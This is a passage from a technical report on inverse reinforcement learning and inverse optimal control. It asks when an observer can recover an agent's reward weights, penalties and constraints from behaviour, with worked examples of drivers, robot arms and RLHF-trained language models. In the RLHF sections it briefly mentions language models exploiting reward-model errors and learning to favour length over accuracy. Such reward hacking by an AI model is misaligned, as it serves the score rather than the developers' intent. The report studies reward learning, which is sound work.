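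If the list omits something the agent cares about, the rank tends to rise to r + n, and then only zero weights solve the equations. In principle, this lets the observer detect an omission, which the rank test in the previous section could not do. But measurement noise also raises the rank to r + n, so with real data the observer has to judge whether the misfit is too large for noise to explain.

Leaving out λ causes serious errors. In a simulation with two state variables, one control and three features, Wanxin Jin and colleagues compared their recovery matrix with earlier methods that don't account for what happens after the observations end. The true weights were 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169. The recovery matrix found them after about 20 steps from every starting point they tried. When observations began at step 6 or later, the earlier methods settled on 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 until the observations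 reached the end of the task. The negative second weight implies that the agent was seeking the feature it most wanted to keep small.

### A robot arm with up to six candidate features

Wanxin Jin and colleagues also tested longer lists of features on a simulated robot arm with two joints, which swings from one pose to another in one second, divided into 2,000 steps. The state has four variables (two angles and two speeds), and the two controls are the torques τ₁ and τ₂ at the joints. The arm's true cost was 0.6τ₁² + 0.4τ₂². The observer began with the features τ₁² and τ₂², then added τ₁³, τ₂³, τ₁⁴ and τ₂⁴ one at a time. The researchers ran the method from nearly every starting point in the movement and averaged the results. The error is the distance between the recovered and true weight vectors, after the best rescaling, as a fraction of the length of the true vector.

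| Features on the list | Minimum steps by the formula | Average steps needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 3 | 129 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 4 | 244 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 4 | 290 | 0.0026 |
| 6 | 5 | 414 | 0.0032 |

Tripling the list of candidate features quadrupled the observation needed, from a twentieth of the movement to a fifth. The error nearly doubled, but only to about a third of one per cent. The arm's objective had two terms throughout, so the simulation measures the effect of not knowing which features matter. It does not show how well the method would work on an arm whose objective had six terms, although the formula gives the same minimum for both cases.

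The method needed 101 steps, although the formula gives three, because counting equations works only if each one adds something new. Three steps of this movement last 1.5 milliseconds, during which the torques hardly change, so the equations are nearly identical. The added features make this worse. In the recovery matrix, the column for τ₁² contains 2τ₁ at each step and the column for τ₁³ contains 3τ₁². While the torque is almost constant, these columns are almost proportional, and the observer can't tell them apart until the torque changes.

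Noise increases the number of steps the method must observe. Almost any table of noisy numbers has full rank, so the method uses *singular values* instead of rank to decide when to stop. The smallest singular value is the least amount by which any solution of length 1 violates the equations, and the next smallest is the least violation by any such solution at right angles to the best one. The method stops when the second number is at least 100 times the first, so that no solution at right angles to the best one fits nearly as well. With two features on the list, raising the noise a hundredfold in two stages lengthened the average observation from 65 steps to 101 and then 289, while the formula's minimum stayed at three. The average error fell from 0.0018 to 0.0010 over the same range, because the stopping rule compensated for the noise by collecting more data.

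The added features also differed greatly in how many extra steps they required. Those for the first joint took 28 and 46, and those for the second took 115 and 124. Under the formula, each would add half a step. An observer could not have predicted the observation time within a factor of 20 from the number of features alone.

### When further observation adds nothing

A single plan governs the arm's whole movement, but many controllers replan at every step. They work out the best sequence of actions for the next T steps, carry out only the first, and plan again from the state they reach. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Zhiyuan Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) works out how many unknown terms an observer can recover from such a controller's behaviour when the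 dynamics are linear and the cost has only quadratic and linear terms.

In that case the agent's action is always a linear function of the state plus a constant:

u = Mx + b

M has mn entries and b has m, and together they contain everything the agent's actions can ever reveal about the cost. If p is the number of unknowns in the cost (after fixing its overall scale) and K the number of observed actions, unique recovery requires

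p ≤ Km and p ≤ m(n + 1)

More observation can satisfy the first condition but not the second. Their example has one state variable, one control and three unknowns. The agent's rule is then a straight line, so any amount of data can reveal only its slope and intercept, and these two values are not enough to determine the three unknowns.

We can see what goes wrong with a driver who plans one step ahead. From distance x she makes a correction u, which takes her to x + u, and her cost is

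½Q(x + u)² + q(x + u) + ½u² + su

The unknowns are Q, q and s. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −(Qx + q + s)/(1 + Q)

Suppose the observer finds that u = 10 − x/2, so the car always settles 20 cm to the right of the centre. The slope gives Q = 1 and the intercept gives q + s = −20. The driver may like being on the right (q = −20, s = 0), or she may like turning the wheel to the right (q = 0, s = −20). The observer can't distinguish these explanations by watching more corrections, because they would all fall on the same line.

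Linear terms can also help, as Zhiyuan Jin and colleagues remark. Without them b is zero and the limit drops to p ≤ mn, so allowing them gives the observer up to m more numbers to work with. For example, let the driver have two reasons to care about her position, with costs ½w₁(x + u)² for straying from the centre and ½w₂(x + u − g)² for straying from a line g centimetres to the right, which leaves room for oncoming lorries. If g = 0, her behaviour reveals only w₁ + w₂. If the observer knows that g = 40, expanding the square produces a linear term, and the rule becomes

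u = −[(w₁ + w₂)x − 40w₂]/(1 + w₁ + w₂)

The same line, u = 10 − x/2, now gives w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5. The observer can recover both weights because the two terms pull the car towards different places.

The same analysis shows which observations add information. With one state variable, two different positions determine the line, and a third adds nothing unless there is noise. With n variables, n + 1 well-placed states determine the whole rule. A new state adds information only if it lies outside the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the earlier ones. If the observer knows the quadratic terms and lacks only the linear ones, a single action provides all the available information.

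An estimated objective can still be useful when the true one has more unknown terms than these limits allow. The same paper's simulation had two state variables, one control, no linear terms and three unknown entries in the cost. The limit was mn = 2, so the observer could not expect to recover the true cost, and the estimate was wrong. The observer still used it to predict the agent's actions in 1,000 new states after the agent's planning horizon was shortened from ten steps to four. The average error was 0.16, compared with 0.70 for an observer who fitted a line to the observed actions.

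A controller with no deadline runs into the same kind of limit. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, give an example that we can read as a cart with position y and speed v. At each step v is added to y, and the agent's push is added to v. One agent minimises y² plus the squared push. Another minimises

y² + αv² + 2αvy

plus the squared push, where α is a small positive number. They behave identically for ever, since v² + 2vy is the next squared position minus the current one. As in the coffee example, shaping has turned one term into three. Zhang and Ringh contrast this with tasks of fixed length, where the observer can recover the cost.

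### Terms that behaviour barely separates

Some terms pass the rank test by only a small margin, so the observer can separate them, but not easily. Suppose a driver may dislike both burning petrol and spending money on it. Roads A and B each take one more litre than the ring road, at a price of 1 per litre on road A and 1.10 on road B. The difference between the two roads' rewards is then 0.1 times the weight on money. If the observer's estimate of that difference is off by 0.05, the estimated weight on money is off by 0.5, and the weight on litres is off by about as much in the other direction. If the prices differ by 1% instead of 10%, the rank is still 2, but the error in the weight on money grows to 5.

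Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, replace the yes or no of the rank test with a number for this margin. Their agent has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and a deadline, and the observer has to learn the dynamics along with the cost. Let θ list the unknown entries of the cost, with the overall scale fixed, and let M be a matrix for which Mθ measures how badly θ violates the conditions for the observed behaviour to be optimal. For the true entries θ* the violation is zero. The index c is the smallest violation that any change of length 1 in θ can produce. When c is zero, some change to the cost has no effect on behaviour. When c is small but positive, the observer can recover the cost in principle, but the error in the estimate θ̂ may be large:

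‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ 2‖(M̂ − M)θ*‖/(c − δ)

where M̂ is the version of M that the observer computes from noisy data, and δ, the size of M̂ − M, must be less than c. It follows that the relative error is at most 2δ/(c − δ). With δ = 0.01, this is 20% if c = 0.11 and 200% if c = 0.02.

Their bound on δ also grows roughly as the square root of the number of entries in the cost, so extra terms raise the possible error even if c stays the same. This effect was mild in their experiments. They simulated two masses joined by springs, with four state variables and two controls, and a chain of six masses, with twelve state variables and four controls. With 30 demonstrations at a moderate noise level, the median squared error, summed over all the entries of the cost, was 0.064 for the small system and 0.110 for the large one. With 1,000 demonstrations, the errors were 0.016 and 0.024. The chain's cost has many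 more entries, so its average error per entry was smaller.

When behaviour depends on the weights in a more complicated way, the observer can check the margin near a particular set of weights. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, change each weight slightly, compute how the optimal movement responds, and tabulate how much the responses overlap. If the movement varies smoothly with the weights and every combination of small changes produces some response, no other nearby weights produce the same behaviour. A large overlap leaves a narrow margin. For example, if two weights each cause a response of size 1 and the overlap is 0.99, raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount changes the movement only 7% as much as raising both.

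Real features often overlap like this. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2025) added noise of between 0.1 and 10 degrees to the joint angles of a simulated movement, then tried to recover the movement and the weights behind it. The error in the recovered movement grew steadily with the noise. At some noise levels, though, the recovered movement matched the true one well but the recovered weights did not match the true weights, so reproducing the movement well is not enough to show that the weights are right. The paper attributes the mismatch to correlated features, such as a joint's speed and its jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes).

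### When each choice gives only an inequality

A neighbour who sees only which road a perfectly optimal driver takes has no equations to solve. Let f_A and f_B list the features of roads A and B. If she takes A, the neighbour learns that

w·(f_A − f_B) ≥ 0

The weights that satisfy this form a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each choice therefore rules out the weights on the other side. Only the direction of w matters, because its scale doesn't affect what a perfectly optimal driver does.

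With two features, the possible directions of the weight vector form a circle. Suppose the driver chooses the faster of two roads that differ only in time, and the one that uses less fuel when two roads differ only in fuel. These choices show that both weights are negative, which rules out three quarters of the circle. With d features, d choices of this kind determine the sign of every weight and leave 2⁻ᵈ of all directions, or about one in a thousand for ten features.

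Despite this apparently rapid progress, the remaining quarter of the circle still runs from a driver who cares only about time to one who cares only about fuel, two directions that are 90 degrees apart. With ten features, some of the remaining directions are still 90 degrees apart. The neighbour from the start of this report is in this position, because he knows the signs of both weights but nothing about their relative size.

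When there are many features, extra constraints on the weights help less than the drop in volume suggests, because a region can be a tiny fraction of the whole and still span a wide angle. If an observer who already knows the signs of all ten weights also learns their complete ranking by size, the share of directions still possible falls from one in 1,024 to one in 3.7 billion, since there are about 3.6 million possible rankings. The remaining region still includes, at its edges, a driver who cares about a single feature and one who cares about all ten equally, and their directions are 72 degrees apart.

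An objective with only two features is much easier to recover. If the observer can set how many minutes the faster road saves per extra litre, each of the agent's choices can halve the remaining arc, so seven choices reduce it from 90 degrees to less than one. If that rate is the same for every pair of roads in a town, the agent's choices can narrow the arc only once.

### Matching behaviour needs less data than recovering weights

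How the demand for data grows with the number of features depends on whether the observer wants the weights or only wants to behave as the agent does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for matching behaviour. Let d be the number of features, R the largest absolute value any of them can take, and assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The observer watches N separate runs of the task, fits a reward, and finds the best policy for it. With probability at least 1 − δ (here a chance of failure), this policy falls short of the agent's own by at most ε per step, judged by the agent's true objective, if

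N = ⌈(32R²/ε²) ln(2d/δ)⌉

and each run is long enough, which doesn't depend on d. For R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 19,173 runs with 10 features, 26,541 with 100 and 33,910 with 1,000. Multiplying the number of features by ten adds about 7,400 runs each time.

The number of runs needed grows slowly with the number of features because the observer needs only the average of each feature. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so a policy that nearly matches every feature average also earns nearly the same reward. More runs make a large error in any one average exponentially less likely. With d averages, the chance that at least one is badly off is at most d times as large, and a number of extra runs proportional to ln d offsets this increase. If all d weights could be as large as 1 at once, the same argument would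 require a number of runs proportional to d² ln d for the same ε.

None of this bounds the error in the weights. The theorem still holds if the same feature is listed twice, but no amount of data can determine how the weight is divided between the copies. A bound on this error must therefore include a measure of how well behaviour separates the features, such as the index c, and even in the best case the bound can't grow as slowly as ln d.

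A counting argument gives the minimum number of choices needed to estimate the direction of w. If the observer watches N choices, each between two options, there are at most 2ᴺ possible sequences of choices, and so at most 2ᴺ different estimates. The directions within 30 degrees of any given estimate make up at most 2⁻ᵈ of the total, where d is the number of features. For every possible direction to lie within 30 degrees of some estimate, 2ᴺ × 2⁻ᵈ must be at least 1, so N must be at least d. For an accuracy of one degree, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 5.8 choices per feature. These minimums hold even if the observer picks each pair of options based on the earlier choices. They also hold for noisily rational agents, since a noisy choice between two options still has only two outcomes.

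In practice, a noisy agent requires far more observation than that. Suppose β = 1 and each feature distinguishes one pair of roads between which the driver is nearly indifferent. Estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 mornings, so ten weights take 4,000 and a hundred take 40,000. The recovery matrix needs far fewer observations because each one is a measured quantity rather than a choice between two options. However, its minimum of (r + n − 1)/m steps also rises in proportion to the number of features once there are many of them.

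## Penalty terms

A penalty for an event, such as paying a toll, is a term with a negative weight, so everything in the last two sections applies to it. Other penalties depend on the policy itself, through the agent's action probabilities. For example, an agent may lose reward for being too predictable or for choosing differently from some standard policy. Such a penalty can make the rest of the objective much easier to recover, but only if the observer knows its form and strength.

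### Penalties for being predictable

The bonus for random choices that some of the agents above receive is also a penalty for being predictable. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and sets the probability pₐ of each action a so as to maximise

Σₐ pₐrₐ − β Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ

The quantity −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ is the *entropy* of the choice. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it takes all of them equally often. At the best probabilities, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so rₐ − β ln pₐ must be the same for every action. For two actions this gives the same formula as for a noisily rational agent:

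r₂ − r₁ = β ln(p₂/p₁)

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, the rewards are 0 and 2. With β = 1, the formula recovers the gap of 2 from the probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. The gap can't be recovered if the penalty is instead based on the squares of the probabilities.

To see why, suppose the penalty is ½(p₁² + p₂²), which is also smallest when the agent takes both actions equally often. If p is the probability of the better action and g the gap between the rewards, the agent maximises

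gp − ½p² − ½(1 − p)²

The slope of this expression is g + 1 − 2p. When g is below 1, the slope reaches zero at p = (1 + g)/2, so a gap of 0.5 gives 75%, and the observer can calculate the gap from the percentage. When g is 1 or more, the agent gains by raising p to 1. The rewards 0 and 2 therefore give probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, as would any other rewards at least 1 apart. Even an observer who knew that the better action was worth 2 could conclude only that the other was worth 1 or less.

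The two penalties differ in how steep they are near zero probability. The entropy penalty becomes infinitely steep as an action's probability shrinks, so the agent always gains by keeping a little probability on the action, however bad it is. The squared penalty has a finite slope at zero, so the agent drops an action that is sufficiently worse than the others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a penalty that becomes infinitely steep near zero also keeps every action in use when the agent makes a sequence of choices. If the agent faces no hard limits, the observer can then recover the reward up to shaping.

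A stronger squared penalty would also have helped in this example. Multiplying the penalty by 4 changes the agent's rule to p = (1 + g/4)/2, so the gap of 2 gives p = 75% and the observer can recover the gap. The agent earns less reward because it takes the worse action a quarter of the time.

### When the observer doesn't know the coefficient

From behaviour, an observer can infer the difference in reward between two actions only as a multiple of β. Even without knowing β, the observer learns which action is better and how the weights compare with one another. If a litre of fuel counts for as much as five minutes at one value of β, it does at every other value. The observer can't learn the overall scale of the weights, and so can't distinguish a driver who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

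A penalty of known size can show the scale of an agent's rewards. Suppose the driver's rewards are in pounds, and the council puts a £1 toll on the better of two roads. Her share of mornings on that road drops from 88% to 82%, so the log-odds drop from 2 to 1.5. A pound is worth 0.5 in log-odds, which makes β equal to 2 and the original gap between the roads £4. The extra term makes the rest of the objective easier to recover, as long as the toll doesn't also change how carefully she chooses.

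### Penalties the agent almost never pays

Suppose two roads are alike except that one carries a penalty, and β = 1. The chance that the driver takes the penalised road on a given trip is about 1 in 22,000 if the penalty is 10, and about 1 in 3.3 million if it is 15. Over a year of 250 commutes, an observer has a 99% chance of never seeing her take the penalised road if the penalty is 10, and will almost certainly never see her take it if the penalty is 15.

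An observer can in principle tell the two penalties apart, because they produce different probabilities, but the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the penalty. If the driver never takes the penalised road in N mornings, the observer can rule out with 95% confidence only penalties below about ln(N/3). This limit is 4.4 after one year and 8.1 after forty.

Guarantees about average error can hide this problem. Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in a recovered reward, but they weight the squared error for each action by how often the agent takes it. If the true penalty is 10 and the estimate is 15, the squared error of 25 adds only about 0.001 to that average, because the agent rarely takes the penalised action. This weighting is reasonable for predicting more of the same behaviour, but less reassuring if the penalised action is the one that worries the observer.

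The penalty would be easier to measure if the driver chose more randomly. At β = 5, she takes the penalised road on 12% of mornings if the penalty is 10 and on 5% if it is 15. The penalty would also be easier to measure if she had a stronger reason to take the penalised road. If that road were worth 9 more than the other apart from the penalty, then at β = 1 she would take it on 27% of mornings with a penalty of 10 and on about 1 in 400 with a penalty of 15.

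When a perfectly optimal driver avoids a toll road, her choice gives only a lower bound on the penalty she assigns to tolls. If the road would have saved her four minutes, the penalty is equivalent to more than four minutes of her time, and any larger penalty fits equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that an optimal agent's behaviour is consistent with any change to the rewards that keeps its chosen actions tied for best and all others worse, by any amount. We can find an upper bound only when the driver takes the toll road. If she does so to save twelve minutes, the penalty is equivalent to at most twelve minutes.

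### Penalties that move with another term

An agent's behaviour may not reveal a penalty even when the penalty always applies. Suppose developers train a language model to write good answers but penalise it for length, and every extra hundred words adds 2 points of quality. If the weight on a point of quality is a and the penalty per hundred words is b, the reward for another hundred words is 2a − b. An observer who finds that this equals 1 can't tell whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 2 and b = 3.

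| Weight on quality (a) | Length penalty (b) | Reward for 100 words that add 2 points | Reward for 100 words of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last objective rewards longer answers regardless of their quality. All three objectives produce the same behaviour until some answers contain padding, which adds length without improving quality.

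In real answers, length and quality are correlated, but not perfectly, so the observer can separate their weights with enough data. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two features multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by about 5, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50.

Developers face the same confusion when they train these models. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes length among the cues that models learn to exploit, because longer answers tend to score higher even when they are no more accurate.

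### The penalty for leaving a reference model

We can treat a language model as an agent whose state is the prompt x and whose action is the whole answer y. After its initial training, developers often adjust it to earn high scores from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why maximising the score alone is risky: the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often add a penalty for departing from a *reference model* π_ref, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, training then aims to maximise

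Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

The sum of the logarithmic terms, Σ_y π(y|x) ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) from the reference model. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models and positive otherwise.

We can find the best policy in three steps. Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and divide by whatever number makes them add up to 1:

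π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Finally, substitute this for r in the training objective. The reference model cancels, leaving

β ln Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) ln(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))

This identity appears in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026). The remaining sum is the divergence from π*, which is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. If training reaches it, the reward is

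r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) = β ln Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train language models on people's preferences without a separate reward model. For an observer, it gives a way to read the reward from two sets of probabilities.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long, and β = 1.

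| Answer | Reward | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 90% | 77% | −0.16 |
| Long | 1 | 10% | 23% | 0.84 |

The logarithms differ by 1, the gap between the rewards. The reward favours the long answer, but the trained model still gives the short one most of the time, so an observer who looked only at the trained model would wrongly conclude that the reward favours the short answer.

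At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every answer. Here it is 0 + 0.16 for the short answer and 1 − 0.84 for the long one. An observer who recovered the objective with the penalty included therefore could not tell which answer the reward favours. To separate the two parts, the observer needs both the reference model and β.

The formula applies to whole answers. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the logarithm for an answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. A token's logarithm multiplied by β equals the reward for that token plus the change in the value of the text so far, which is potential shaping. If the reward model scores only the finished answer, a token can therefore have a large logarithm just because it makes a high score likely.

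### Why comparisons between prompts disappear

Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the trained model, because the model doesn't affect which prompts it gets and the probabilities of its answers to each prompt always add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same best policy whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This amount corresponds to the unknown value v(s) in the driver's case, except that here the episode ends after one choice, so the amounts for different prompts are not linked.

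The observer can therefore learn which of two poems, or which of two pieces of tax advice, earns a higher reward, but not whether poems earn more than tax advice. The observer also can't tell whether the best answer to a prompt scored well or only better than the other answers.

The original training data have the same gap. In the standard model of human preferences, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. When people compare answers to the same prompt, c(x) cancels, so the reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero. This is harmless for retraining a model on the same prompts.

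### When the formula doesn't apply

Some other penalties on departing from the reference model allow the same kind of recovery. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, consider penalties of the form β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where f is a convex function. They show that

r(x,y) = β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + constant

if the reference model gives every answer some probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is undefined at zero. The KL penalty above meets these conditions, and so does KL with the two models swapped. The squared penalty f(u) = (u − 1)² doesn't. If the model never gives some answer, the formula for its reward contains an extra unknown amount, which can be as large as one likes.

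This is the earlier two-action example in another form. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, with β = 1 and the squared penalty, the better answer's probability rises to 75% at a reward gap of 2 and to 100% at a gap of 4. Larger gaps produce the same behaviour. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows more generally that when f′ has a finite limit at zero, answers with low enough rewards get a probability of exactly zero. Adding a second penalty can fix this. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) list the squared penalty plus KL as suitable, because the KL part keeps every answer possible.

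The observer must also know what coefficient the developers gave the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. An observer who knew only that the coefficient was between 0.001 and 0.1 could recover the size of the rewards only to within a factor of 100.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a method that keeps the penalty but replaces the reference model during training. Suppose the developers train a model to its optimum, make the result the new reference, and train to the optimum again with the same reward. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt, so the final model's probabilities differ from the original's by a factor of exp(2r/β), up to a similar constant. An observer who compares only these two models would infer differences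 in reward twice as large as the true ones.

The code may not apply the penalty that the developers intended. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined four ways of estimating the KL penalty and adding it to training. Only one gives the correct update on average. Another gives an average update of zero, so the penalty doesn't pull the model towards the reference even though its coefficient appears in the settings.

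The version in a popular method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is also incorrect in this sense. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this training settles if we ignore a cap on the size of each update. In place of β ln(π/π_ref), the answer's expected score relative to the model's average is

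β(1 − π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x))

With groups of two, the higher reward always becomes 1 and the lower −1, so the training uses only the ranking. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun report as the default in a Hugging Face training library. The trained model then gives the better answer 98% of the time, whether its reward is higher by 0.1 or by 100. An observer who applied the logarithmic formula would infer a reward gap of 0.16 in both cases.

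With very large groups and at least three possible answers, an observer can recover the relative spacing of the rewards. But GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by a different standard deviation, so the observer loses each prompt's scale as well as its additive constant.

Other developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, leaves it out because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answers, and the observer could again infer only that those answers score at least as high as the others, not by how much. Training normally stops before the policy reaches that point, but the remaining randomness depends on the course of training, and the observer has no known β for converting it into rewards.

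### From the total to its terms

Even when the formula applies, it returns one number for each answer, and that number may be the sum of several terms. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes a typical reward for mathematical problems: 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, −2 if the model doesn't mark a final answer in the required way, and a further penalty for running too long. The paper's main experiments use no KL penalty, so the formula wouldn't recover this reward. But if an observer learned the total some other way, a −2 could mean either that the model didn't mark a final answer as required or that its answer was wrong and the length penalty was 1.

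To divide the total among features, the observer needs a list of them and a version of the rank test. Since c(x) is unknown, only differences between answers to the same prompt count. The observer can subtract each feature's average within each prompt and check whether any combination of the resulting values is zero for every answer. A bonus for all mathematical prompts fails this test because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Length and quality fail together if one is always a fixed multiple of the other. Beigi and colleagues split a recovered reward using more learned features than there are quantities for them to describe. Many splits could then give the same total, and their method selects one by allowing only a few features to be active at a time.

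Penalties on the policy add terms that such a list doesn't contain. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), some of the training runs use both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with its own coefficient. If the entropy coefficient is α, the derivation above gives

r(x,y) = (α + β) ln π(y|x) − β ln π_ref(y|x) + c(x)

With β = 0, this becomes α ln π(y|x) + c(x), the form that *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives for training without a reference model. We can apply all three versions to the earlier example, in which the short answer's probability fell from 90% to 77% and the long answer's rose from 10% to 23%.

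| Penalties the observer assumes | Reward of the long answer minus that of the short one |
|---|---|
| KL with β = 1 | 1.0 |
| KL with β = 1 and entropy with α = 1 | −0.2 |
| Entropy with α = 1 | −1.2 |

The same probabilities imply a preference for the long answer, near indifference, or a preference for the short one, depending on the training settings assumed. More samples from the two models can't show which is right, but knowing the settings the developers used could.

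## Constraints on what the agent may do

A constraint limits how much of something an agent may have, however much the agent wants it. A penalty, by contrast, still lets the agent have more if it is willing to accept the penalty. Suppose the driver's employer pays for the toll road on at most three mornings in four, and she never takes it at her own expense. If she uses the full allowance, an observer can tell that she would like to take the toll road more often, but not how strongly.

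### What an active constraint hides

The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward r, it has one or more *constraint costs* Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and so on, each of which gives every state and action a number. The agent need not mind these costs, but it must keep their averages below fixed limits. With the randomness bonus, it maximises

(1 − γ) E Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) + βH(sₜ)]

subject to

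(1 − γ) E Σₜ γᵗ Ψᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ bᵢ, for every i

where H(s) is the entropy of its choice in state s and bᵢ is the limit on cost i. The factor 1 − γ turns each discounted sum into an average per step. For the toll road, Ψ is 1 on mornings when the driver takes it and 0 otherwise, and b is 0.75. A constraint is *active* if the agent goes right up to the limit and would do otherwise without it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work through an example that fits this driver. The rewards are again 0 for the free road and 2 for the toll road, with β = 1, so she would take the toll road on 88% of mornings without a limit. With the limit, she takes it on 75%.

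An observer who hasn't heard about the allowance applies the usual formula and gets a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, a little over half the true figure. An observer who knows about it can avoid this mistake but can't recover the right number. If the gap is g and she takes the toll road with probability p, the slope of her objective is

g − ln[p/(1 − p)]

At p = 0.75 this is g − 1.10. When g is above 1.10 she would gain by raising p, and only the limit stops her. Gaps of 1.10, 2 and 200 therefore all produce the same mornings, and the observer can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10.

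If the employer had paid for nine mornings in ten, she would have stayed at 88%, below the limit, and the observer could have recovered the gap of 2 exactly. In a small sample it can be hard to tell whether the limit is affecting her choices. If she takes the toll road on 74 mornings out of 100, she may have a gap of 1.05 and not want to take it more often, or she may have a gap of 50 and be restricted by the limit.

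The general result is Theorem 4.5 of the same paper. For an agent with the randomness bonus, a reward fits the observed policy exactly when it has the form

r = β ln π + (E − γP)v + Σᵢ ξᵢΨᵢ, with every ξᵢ ≥ 0

where the last sum includes only the active constraints. The first two terms are the formula for an agent without constraints, and v can again be any function of the state. Each active constraint then adds a direction, given by its own cost, along which the reward can grow without any change in behaviour. Inactive constraints add nothing. For the driver, β ln π is −1.39 for the free road and −0.29 for the toll road. Adding 1.39 to both, which is a shaping term, gives 0 and 1.10, and the true rewards correspond to ξ = 0.90.

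For agents that drop some actions altogether, such as those with the squared penalty, the theorem also includes the ambiguity that this causes.

An outright ban hides more about an agent's objective than an allowance does. If the driver may never take the toll road, her behaviour gives no lower bound on what the road is worth to her. She may want very much to take it, or she may dislike it so much that she would avoid it even without the ban.

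Limits on movement have the same effect. Suppose a driver sets the throttle u between 0 and 1 to minimise ½u² − wu, where w is the weight she puts on speed. She chooses u = w if w is below 1 and full throttle otherwise, so an observer can infer w from the throttle only when w is below 1. Yu and Wang prove that, under limits of this kind, the best movement changes continuously with the weights. It can still have a kink, as it does here at w = 1, because a small change in the weights can push a control onto its limit or release it. At a kink, the observer can't use the check that compares how the movement responds to small changes in each weight. Where a control stays at its limit despite such changes, that part of the movement doesn't respond, and the observer has to find the weights from the rest.

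### The rank test with constraints

The test for whether a list of features determines the reward needs only a small change. Let Ψ be the table with one column for each constraint cost, and place it beside the table of shaping terms:

Ξ = [E − γP, Ψ]

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the observer can recover the reward exactly if

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

This requires that no combination of the features can reproduce a shaping term, a constraint cost or a mixture of the two. Theorem 4.5 allows the columns of inactive constraints to be left out, which makes the test easier to pass.

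The delivery driver who is always at home or in town revealed her weights on fuel and on time in town through her behaviour. This changes if her employer rations fuel and she uses the whole ration. The four columns for fuel, time in town and shaping are still independent, but the constraint cost duplicates the fuel column. All the tables together have rank 4, which is less than the sum of the two separate ranks, 2 and 3, so the test fails. The observer can still recover the weight on time in town, but gets only a lower bound on the weight on fuel. If an observer unaware of the ration would estimate −3 per litre, the true weight could be −3, −1 or even positive. A positive weight would mean that she enjoys driving and saves fuel only because of the ration.

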